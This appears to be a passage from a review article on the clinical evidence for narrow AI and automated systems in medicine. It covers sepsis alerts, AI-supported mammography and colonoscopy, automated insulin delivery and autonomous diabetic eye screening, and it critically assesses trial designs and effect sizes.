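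Lin and colleagues do not know exactly how the warnings prevented deaths, but flagged patients received more intensive care. Because the same doctors treated both groups, some of the benefit may have reached the control patients. The doctors may also have given flagged patients time that equally ill control patients needed, which would inflate the measured benefit. Many of the authors could profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

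CONCERN looks for any kind of deterioration. Nurses who are worried about a patient check more often and write more, sometimes before the vital signs change. The system turns these patterns into an hourly score and shows it to the whole team as a green, yellow or red icon. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomized 74 units in four hospitals, half of them to the alert. Both groups ran at the same time, which protects the comparison from the changes over time that complicate SCREEN. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, and NEJM Journal Watch calculates that one fewer patient died for every 250 admitted.

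A weakness of the trial is that its analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so it counted a death only if no cardiac arrest, sepsis or unplanned move to intensive care had come before it. Unplanned moves rose by 25% in the alert group. The alert may have saved lives this way, since staff could have moved patients while there was still time to help. But the analysis did not count the death of a patient who moved to intensive care and died there, so the extra moves would lower the count even if just as many patients died. The fall in all hospital deaths could be much smaller than 36%.

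*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is the protocol for another randomized trial, a stepped-wedge trial in Korea.

### How much intelligence the gain needed

SCREEN's alert uses no machine learning. It applies qSOFA, a rule doctors already knew, which can be calculated by hand. The rule gives one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, a breathing rate of 22 or more a minute, and reduced alertness on a standard bedside scale. Two points within 12 hours trigger the alert. Yet the adjusted reduction in deaths was about the same as with the ECG network. This suggests that a hospital can gain a lot from making sure somebody acts on measurements it already has, although the trials involved different patients and so don't show that the rule is as good as the network.

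Simple rules showed no benefit in two randomized trials of electronic sepsis screening in intensive care, with 442 and 417 patients, which Arabi and colleagues cite in their protocol. Nurses and doctors already watch those patients closely, so alerts can add less. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomized trials that predate SCREEN. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, close to SCREEN's figure, but with only 3,409 patients the confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18. Patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner in the four trials that reported timing.

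The protocol also describes a more direct test of whether machine learning adds anything. All patients in two intensive care units had an existing electronic sepsis alert, and a random half also had a machine-learning score. Mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with the score, and the average stay was 10.3 days instead of 13.0. The trial had only 142 patients, so the mortality difference comes to about nine deaths, and the benefit is probably exaggerated.

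CONCERN is a narrow model that learns from clinicians' behaviour, like Epic's first model. It helps by passing nurses' worry on to doctors who may not have noticed it. Sarah Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without the nurses' judgement.

The ECG alert depends most on what the network can detect, since a doctor can't reliably read a 90-day risk of death from the trace. But the network's score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and an existing early-warning score. The trial did not test whether an alert based on those simpler measures would have worked as well.

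### What staff do with an alert

The designers of these systems chose carefully who would see the alert. At UCSD, an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and seldom has a given chart open, so COMPOSER alerts the nurse, who decides whether to call the doctor. In SCREEN, the nurse had to notify a doctor and record doing so, and the doctor had to record whether the patient seemed to have sepsis. The ward's charge nurse also got a sound and a message on a handheld device. Managers could see each ward's response times and received a report every two weeks.

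Staff responded to most of these alerts. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged more than 70% of SCREEN's alerts, and nurses at UCSD closed only about 6% without giving an answer. But at one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). The number of alerts also matters, and COMPOSER sent each nurse an average of only 1.65 a month.

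Clinicians seem able to trust an alert system even when most of its alerts are wrong. Among patients not yet on antibiotics, about one in six TREWS alerts was correct. Yet AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that clinicians were much more likely to evaluate the alerts than in earlier studies, because they had come to trust the system. Nurses and intensive care doctors had helped design TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test* treats their involvement as a major reason for TREWS's better record, but adds that TREWS also differed from Epic's model in its training data, definition of sepsis and institutional support.

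Most of these alerts also ran close to where their developers built them. Johns Hopkins and UCSD tested their own systems. Rossetti and colleagues trained CONCERN on records from one of the two health systems in the trial and checked it at the other. Epic, by contrast, sold one formula to hundreds of hospitals.

It is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the software. SCREEN's awareness campaign ran in all five hospitals from the start, so it can't explain a difference between wards. But each ward got the training, the reports and the duty to respond together with the alert, so the trial tests the whole package. Such a package can speed up treatment. In a Thai trial that randomized clusters of patients, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, against about 60% without one, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems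 for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025).

More autonomy might have sped up some steps. In SCREEN, only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test within 12 hours of the alert, and software could order that test by itself at little risk. Automatic treatment would be riskier. The rule flagged about 15% of patients on the wards with the alert, far more than could have had sepsis, and the extra *C. difficile* infections show the harm unneeded antibiotics might do.

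### Whether an alert works in other hospitals

Duke University Hospital built a deep-learning alert, Sepsis Watch, which updates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUC was 0.91 to 0.96 and varied little between departments. So a narrow model can stay accurate outside the university hospital where it was built.

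The false alarms probably carried over too. Valan and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.18 to 0.25, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct across all possible thresholds. An AUC above 0.9 can also depend on how researchers score the predictions, as Tuttle and colleagues found with Epic's second version.

Other models have performed poorly in new settings. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a sepsis model on US intensive care records and applied it, without retraining, to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67, and to 0.61 when they scored only one prediction per patient, six hours before onset. The Berlin data had no culture results, so the researchers defined sepsis from antibiotic use, which may explain some of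 the drop. Retraining the model on local data would be the obvious remedy.

The Summa study measured accuracy but not survival. Boussina and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had reported patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch at Duke either. It is less clear whether the benefit of any of these alerts would carry over to a hospital without the same staff and procedures. Only SCREEN and CONCERN, which each included several hospitals, begin to address this.

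### Language models that read the notes

Many false sepsis alarms come from patients with another illness that a doctor has already described in the notes. To reduce these alarms, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to COMPOSER in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. COMPOSER scores above 0.75 trigger an alert as before. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where most alarms are false, the language model searches the notes for a fixed list of signs and symptoms. A separate probability formula uses its findings to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it. Scores in this range trigger an alert only if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

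The researchers ran the system silently for six weeks in 2024 on 754 emergency encounters. COMPOSER alone caught 71% of sepsis cases, and 25% of its alarms were correct. Adding the language model left the share of cases caught at 71% and raised the share of correct alarms to 58%, close to the 60% target that Kamran and colleagues cite.

The scoring made the combined system look better than it was, however. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five. For a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. Nurses would receive an alert whenever severe sepsis was in the top five, so more of their alarms would be false than the 58% implies. This may help explain why the gain was so modest once the system went live. But two authors reviewed 50 of the combined system's false alarms and agreed that 31 of those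 patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so some of the false alarms were useful.

Shashikumar and colleagues also tried a more general approach, in which the language model read the notes and decided whether the patient had sepsis. Used that way for the uncertain scores, it caught 34% of cases, and 35% of alarms were correct. It did better when it only looked up facts for a narrow formula to weigh. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023 that is far weaker than current ones, so a newer model might well reverse this result.

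UCSD has also used a language model to check care after the fact. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) randomized 66 emergency doctors to standard practice or to quick feedback on whether each patient's treatment had met the national sepsis standard. Compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without it. The largest difference was in a fluid requirement, where compliance depends heavily on how doctors document care, so part of the gain may be better paperwork. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but with 301 patients the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

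## AI reading of mammograms and colonoscopy video

A hospital alert helps only if someone has time to act on it. Software for breast screening can help without giving anyone a new task, because radiologists already read every scan and each programme has a procedure for women whose scans look suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence that AI improves image reading is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy.

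European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, because a second reader catches cancers that the first one misses. Few women screened have cancer, so radiologists spend most of this time on normal images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes screening programmes that are short of radiologists, who read hundreds of images a week.

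### How the software divides up the reading

The largest body of evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomized trial in southwest Sweden. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. A commercial program called Transpara analyses the images of both breasts and gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

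For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious areas. Radiologists see the score from the start but first look at the images without the marks. If an examination is in roughly the top 1% for risk, they have instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm. A radiologist makes every final decision.

The developers built Transpara with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and the developers also marked visible tumours that radiologists had missed on earlier scans. The trial's interim results show that Transpara's scores separate high-risk scans from low-risk ones well.

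| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

### What MASAI found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The first four rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The rest come from the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026). The interval cancer counts are calculated from the published rates.

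| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers at screening, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found the same reduction in readings. Lång and colleagues estimate that this reduction would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 examinations an hour. Sensitivity was also higher with AI in women with extremely dense breasts, whose tissue can hide tumours. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports sensitivity in this group as 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

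An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were too small to see at screening, and others were visible but radiologists missed them. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, and a programme can always find more cancers by finding harmless ones, so the number of interval cancers is a better guide to a programme's value than the number of cancers it finds.

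MASAI mainly tested whether the AI group would have too many interval cancers, since most of its scans had one reader instead of two. The trial used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The limit, set in advance, was 20% more interval cancers, which was considered acceptable because AI would save work. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the limit, so the method passed. But the interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a real 12% reduction at these rates.

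The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, for a total of 420 cancers against 355 in a control group of nearly the same size. Chance would seldom produce a gap that wide. Many of the extra 65 are probably tumours that will be found in the control group at a later screening. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the woman. Both raise sensitivity. If the AI group had found only 11 more cancers at screening, to match its 11 fewer interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 273 out of 355, or 77%.

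The types of cancer are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, including 21 of subtypes that usually grow faster. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began and may never do so. About half of these were high-grade, and detections of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

### Why nobody has measured deaths

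*Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* finds no direct evidence that AI-supported screening improves survival. Most women whose cancer is found at screening live for many years, so deaths accumulate slowly. If 10% of the women with cancer in the MASAI trial's control group died of it within ten years, that would be about 36 deaths. If AI prevented a tenth of those, the two groups, each with more than 50,000 women, would differ by three or four deaths.

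The evidence for mammography took years to build up. The Swedish two-county trial compared screening with no screening, a much bigger difference than that between two ways of reading mammograms. Even there, *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?* (Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues, 1987) reported that the reduction in breast cancer deaths had grown with a further year of follow-up. A long trial of AI would also have to keep the control group away from it, which may be hard because several Swedish and Danish programmes already use AI, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

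### Results from other countries

The workload saving has appeared in several places, but the gain in cancer detection is less consistent. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found that AI-supported reading detected about as many cancers as double reading, with no change in recalls. The detection ratio was 1.01, compared with 1.29 in MASAI. Part of the difference may come from retrospective studies, in which the software rereads old scans and nobody recalls the women it flags. If every radiologist missed a tumour, the software gets credit for finding it only if the tumour is diagnosed later.

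*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen, Scotland, that added AI after the usual double reading. The software flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. Radiologists looked again, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. The researchers also simulated using the software as a second reader and estimated that combining the two uses could reduce workload by up to 31%. That estimate assumes that radiologists would read the same way if the software were actually the second reader. For Denmark, where one region already uses AI routinely, the researchers cite a 33.5% reduction in workload, a 20.5% reduction in recalls and one more cancer found per 1,000 women.

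*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 old mammograms from five UK screening services, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the study counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds. When the researchers ran it on live scans at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold, a problem hospitals also have with sepsis alerts.

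OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a Spanish study in which software labelled low-risk scans normal by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The study included 31,301 women, and about two thirds of the scans didn't need a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. In Sweden, MASAI's interim figures suggest that letting the software clear every examination it scored 1 to 7 would have removed two thirds of the remaining readings and missed at most 6 of 244 cancers. Some of those 6 women may have been recalled because they reported a lump. The software doesn't receive such reports, so a programme would still need to send women with symptoms to a person. Software for diabetic eye disease already makes some screening decisions without a clinician.

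Letting the software recall women on its own would have a much larger downside. If it had recalled every woman with a score of 10, it would have added about 2,460 recalls to the 861 that radiologists made. At the trial's final interval cancer rate, the whole AI group at that stage would have had only about 62 interval cancers.

A larger UK trial, EDITH, has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

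### Polyps on colonoscopy video

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes them on the spot. Detection software analyses the live video and marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points, according to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

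It is less clear that finding these extra adenomas helps patients. Most adenomas never become cancer, and the detection rate counts a patient with one tiny growth the same as a patient with a large one. Patients of doctors with high detection rates do have fewer cancers later, but those doctors may be more thorough in general. Software that mostly finds extra tiny growths could raise the rate without giving the same protection, while still leading to more removals and follow-up colonoscopies. A rise in detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, would be better evidence of benefit.

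In the study by Budzyń and colleagues, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points between two periods, but the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was nearly the same, at 0.062 in one period and 0.063 in the other. However, doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas, too few to rule out an increase or decrease of up to half.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors who get used to polyp-detection software become worse without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, and after that the date of each colonoscopy determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.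 Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

The study was observational, so other changes could have contributed to the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which would have helped test the second explanation. The rate also fell most in the centres where it had been highest, as it would if their earlier results had been partly luck.

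In the later period, colonoscopies done with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, compared with 22.4% for those done without it and 28.4% before the software was introduced. If AI usually raises detection, this suggests that something besides lost skill lowered the rate for everyone. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the control groups in earlier randomized trials may also have included doctors whose unaided work had got worse, which would make AI look more useful than it is.

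The fall also seems too fast for the doctors to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each did about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies in the later period. A lapse of attention is more plausible, since a doctor who expects a mark on the screen may search less actively. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using polyp detection, and another in which people reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. A trial that switched the same doctors between periods with and without AI would provide better evidence than either study.

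Loss of skill matters more because the software sometimes fails. In Aberdeen, a coding error stopped the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software, and the software could not read the images of another 1,260. Together, these women were more than a third of those who should have had an AI reading. Any programme that depends on software needs people who can read images without it, and a more autonomous system would give them less practice.

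Screening programmes can limit how much radiologists rely on AI by choosing when to show them its output. In Aberdeen, radiologists saw the software's opinion only after they had finished their own reading. MASAI showed them its risk scores before they had finished, because Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing a scan was high-risk would make radiologists look harder. False alarms did not rise, but Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow with time.

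### Why a narrow tool fits, and what a general one might add

Reading a mammogram is close to an ideal job for a narrow tool. The input is a few images in a standard format, the question is whether to recall the woman, and screening programmes already have a way to follow up the answer. The training data are also better than those behind Epic's first sepsis model, which learned from hospitals' billing decisions. Biopsies show whether a suspicious area is cancer, and cancer registries show which cancers radiologists missed. Colonoscopy has the same advantages, but removing a growth that the software marks is so easy that doctors may remove harmless ones.

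The Aberdeen study gives the best indication of what more general software could add. When radiologists decided not to recall a woman the software had flagged, the reason in 54% of cases was that her earlier mammograms looked the same, and in another 4% it was past surgery or an earlier investigation that had found no cancer. A model that could read a woman's earlier images and medical records might have avoided these flags, about 750 in all.

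This would have saved little time, however, because radiologists spent less than a minute on roughly nine in ten of the flagged scans. Reviewing all 750 flags at 30 to 60 seconds each would take 6 to 12 hours. The greater benefit would be accuracy, since a programme could lower the software's threshold and catch more cancers without recalling more women. Using earlier images does not require a general model either, because developers could give a narrow one two sets of images to compare. It is too early to say that the radiologists were right to rely on the earlier scans, because the study does not yet have its three-year follow-up for interval cancers.

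All the trials here tested specialised image readers, so they can't show whether a general-purpose model that uses a patient's whole medical record would find more cancers or raise fewer false alarms than a narrow tool.

Better image reading alone may have limits. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Several programs have reached an AUC of about 0.92 or 0.93, and the paper suggests that this may be close to the maximum for software working alone. Some tumours are probably not visible on the mammogram, so a more intelligent reader couldn't find them either.

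MRI can sometimes find cancers that a mammogram misses. ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish randomized trial published in November 2026, used a narrow AI tool to select women who had a clear mammogram but a high risk of cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the trial randomized 1,315 of these women to an extra MRI scan or no extra scan. Over 27 months, interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 3 women with MRI and 17 without, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

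MRI is too expensive to offer to everyone, so ScreenTrustMRI used AI software to choose who should have it. The trial did not compare the software with a simpler rule, such as offering MRI to women with the densest breasts. DENSE, an earlier trial that used that rule, prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 19.4 in ScreenTrustMRI. This favours the AI, but the two trials studied different populations.

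## Diabetes devices that decide without a clinician

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist decided whether to recall each woman, but regulators have approved narrow diabetes software that acts without a clinician's agreement. Some of it doses insulin day and night, and some decides which patients need to see an eye doctor.

Insulin moves sugar out of the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none, and many people with type 2, whose bodies respond poorly to it, eventually need injections as well. Over the years, too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and a severe lack can quickly cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, blood sugar so low that the person needs someone else's help. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and sleep, so people who inject insulin have to keep adjusting it, which they can't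 do while asleep.

### How automated insulin delivery works

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a pump delivers fast-acting insulin, and a control algorithm sets the dose. In one such system, Omnipod 5, the software calculates a new dose every five minutes, aiming for a glucose level that the user sets between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Control-IQ, an algorithm from Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Innolitics' *DEN190034* (2019). It raises, lowers or stops the background flow of insulin, and can add larger correction doses.

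Suppose a woman's glucose is 150 mg/dL and rising by 1 mg/dL a minute. In half an hour it will reach 180, 70 above a target of 110. If one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, she needs 1.4 units. Earlier doses still have 0.9 units left to act, so she needs only 0.5 more. The pump gives part of that, and the software recalculates five minutes later. If the next readings show her glucose falling fast, the software stops the insulin.

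Many systems do this with a method called model predictive control. The software uses equations for how food and insulin change blood sugar to forecast the effect of possible doses, and picks the series of doses with the lowest cost. A typical cost is

J = Σ (Gₖ − G*)² + λ Σ (uₖ − u₀)²

where Gₖ is the forecast glucose at step k, G* is the target, uₖ is the dose at that step and u₀ is the usual background dose. The pump gives only the first dose in the series before the software starts again with a new reading. A larger λ penalizes unusual doses more heavily and makes the system more cautious. A trial in 36 adults, *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, used a less aggressive version of its developers' earlier algorithm for the sake of safety.

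If Omnipod 5 receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it gives no more than a preset background dose. The FDA's original clearance excluded some users, including pregnant women and people on dialysis. It also warned against use with hydroxyurea, a drug that can make the sensor read too high and so cause the software to give too much insulin.

Patients still have to replace the sensor and pump, answer alarms and eat sugar when their glucose runs low. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a podcast for clinicians, reports that current systems still rely on users to announce meals and exercise. Some systems need less detail than others. The "bionic pancreas", for example, needs only the patient's weight to start and doesn't require carbohydrate counting, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report.

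### Autonomy without machine learning

Model predictive control is a classical engineering method that oil refineries and chemical plants used decades before the current wave of AI. Its designers write down the equations, and the software adjusts a few settings for each patient, such as total daily insulin. Unlike mammography software, it does not have to learn from millions of examples.

These devices are therefore weak evidence for what machine learning has done for patients, and counting them as achievements of narrow AI stretches the term. They are much better evidence about autonomy. A controller that makes 288 dosing decisions a day without a clinician is more autonomous than any of the hospital alerts, but it can do only one task, using fairly simple mathematics. In Aguirre's scheme, it is high in autonomy and low in both generality and intelligence.

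### What the insulin trials found

The usual measure is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019), the main type 1 trial of Control-IQ, compared the automated system with a pump and sensor that were not linked in this way. All 168 participants finished the trial, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*. The table also includes two trials of Control-IQ in children, reported in NHS's *Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* and *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation*, and one in type 2 diabetes.

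| Patients | Number | Length | Time in range, automated | Time in range, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, aged 14 and over | 168 | 6 months | 61% to 71% | 59% to 59% |
| Type 1, aged 6–13 | 101 | 16 weeks | 53% to 67% | 51% to 55% |
| Type 1, aged 2–6 | 102 | 13 weeks | 57% to 69% | 55% to 56% |
| Type 2, adults | 319 | 13 weeks | 48% to 64% | 51% to 52% |

*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomized trials in type 1 diabetes. Time in range was 11.75 percentage points higher with Control-IQ, or about 2.8 more hours a day. HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over about three months, was 0.38 percentage points lower. The gain seems to last. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, time in range among over 9,000 users stayed more than 10 percentage points above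 its starting level all year, and the median user had automation switched on 94% of the time. That analysis included only people who used the system for a full year, so it leaves out anyone who stopped sooner.

Severe hypoglycaemia is rare, so there is much less evidence on it. Among the children aged 2 to 6, it happened twice in the 68 with automated delivery and once in the other 34, the same rate. *Three months use of Hybrid Closed Loop Systems improves glycated hemoglobin levels*, a meta-analysis of trials in children and adolescents, found severe episodes in 2.6% of those with automated systems and 1.0% of the others. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.77 to 6.23, so it is unclear from these trials whether the devices raise the risk or slightly lower it. Time spent at low glucose was about the same in both groups.

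None of these trials lasted long enough to count cases of blindness or kidney failure. The reason to expect fewer cases with automated insulin delivery is the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which reported in 1993 that tighter glucose control in type 1 diabetes greatly reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. It also found about three times as many episodes of severe low blood glucose. Automated delivery lowers HbA1c by less than tighter control did in that trial, but it doesn't increase time spent at low glucose.

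Some harms have little to do with the algorithm. In the uncontrolled study behind Omnipod 5's clearance, 240 people used the system for 13 weeks. Three had severe hypoglycaemia, which the FDA's review does not attribute to the automated dosing, and one had ketoacidosis after a suspected failure at the site where insulin enters the body. A more capable controller might detect such a failure sooner, but it couldn't deliver insulin through the failed site.

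### Type 2 diabetes, and when advice is enough

The type 2 results in the table come from Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025), *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, which Tandem paid for. HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with automated delivery and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it. One patient, in the automated group, had severely low blood sugar. Kitsios and Trakatelli (2026), in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, report that patients gained an average of 2.4 kg with automated delivery and 0.9 kg without it. Post, in *Are automated insulin delivery devices useful*, calls the glucose results impressive but notes that the trial did not include clinical outcomes and that the systems are expensive.

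Newer studies also found benefits. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a 13-week study of another system, twiist, in 307 adults with type 2 diabetes, whose HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 7.4%. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may come from the extra attention that study patients get. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomized trials and found a gain of 22 points in time in range, compared with 14 points in Kudva's trial.

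The design of the comparison may explain part of that gap. Both groups in Kudva's trial could see their glucose readings, but Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, hid the readings from patients during the comparison period. Time in range was 66% with automation and 32% without, but some of that difference may come from patients being able to see their glucose.

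Daly's system is still notable because patients did not announce meals. Doing without announcements is harder in type 1 diabetes because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it, so a controller that waits for the rise responds too late. Bellini (2026), in another episode of *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports early results from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, which suggest that a new algorithm may keep glucose on target without announcements. A general assistant that could detect when its user was about to eat would help, but so would faster insulin or a button that the user presses before eating.

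Insulin-dosing algorithms do not always need to act autonomously. UVA Health's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a trial in which an algorithm recommended a change in insulin dose once a week and patients made the change themselves. Their time in range rose from 54% to 75%, while it rose from 50% to 55% for patients who adjusted their own doses from self-monitored readings. The trial had only 30 patients, who were early in insulin treatment and took one dose a day. Patients like these can easily make each change themselves, but nobody can approve a new dose every five minutes.

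### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment can prevent most of the resulting blindness, but fewer than half of US patients have eye exams as often as they should, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial tested IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which lets a primary care clinic do the exam itself.

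A member of the clinic's staff with four hours of training takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough and, if they aren't, prompts the operator to retake them. After three failed attempts, the operator uses drops to widen the pupils. A second algorithm then checks the pictures for signs of disease, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It uses a separate detector for each sign, and most of the detectors are neural networks. No clinician reads the images, and the algorithm combines the findings to report either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should come back in 12 months.

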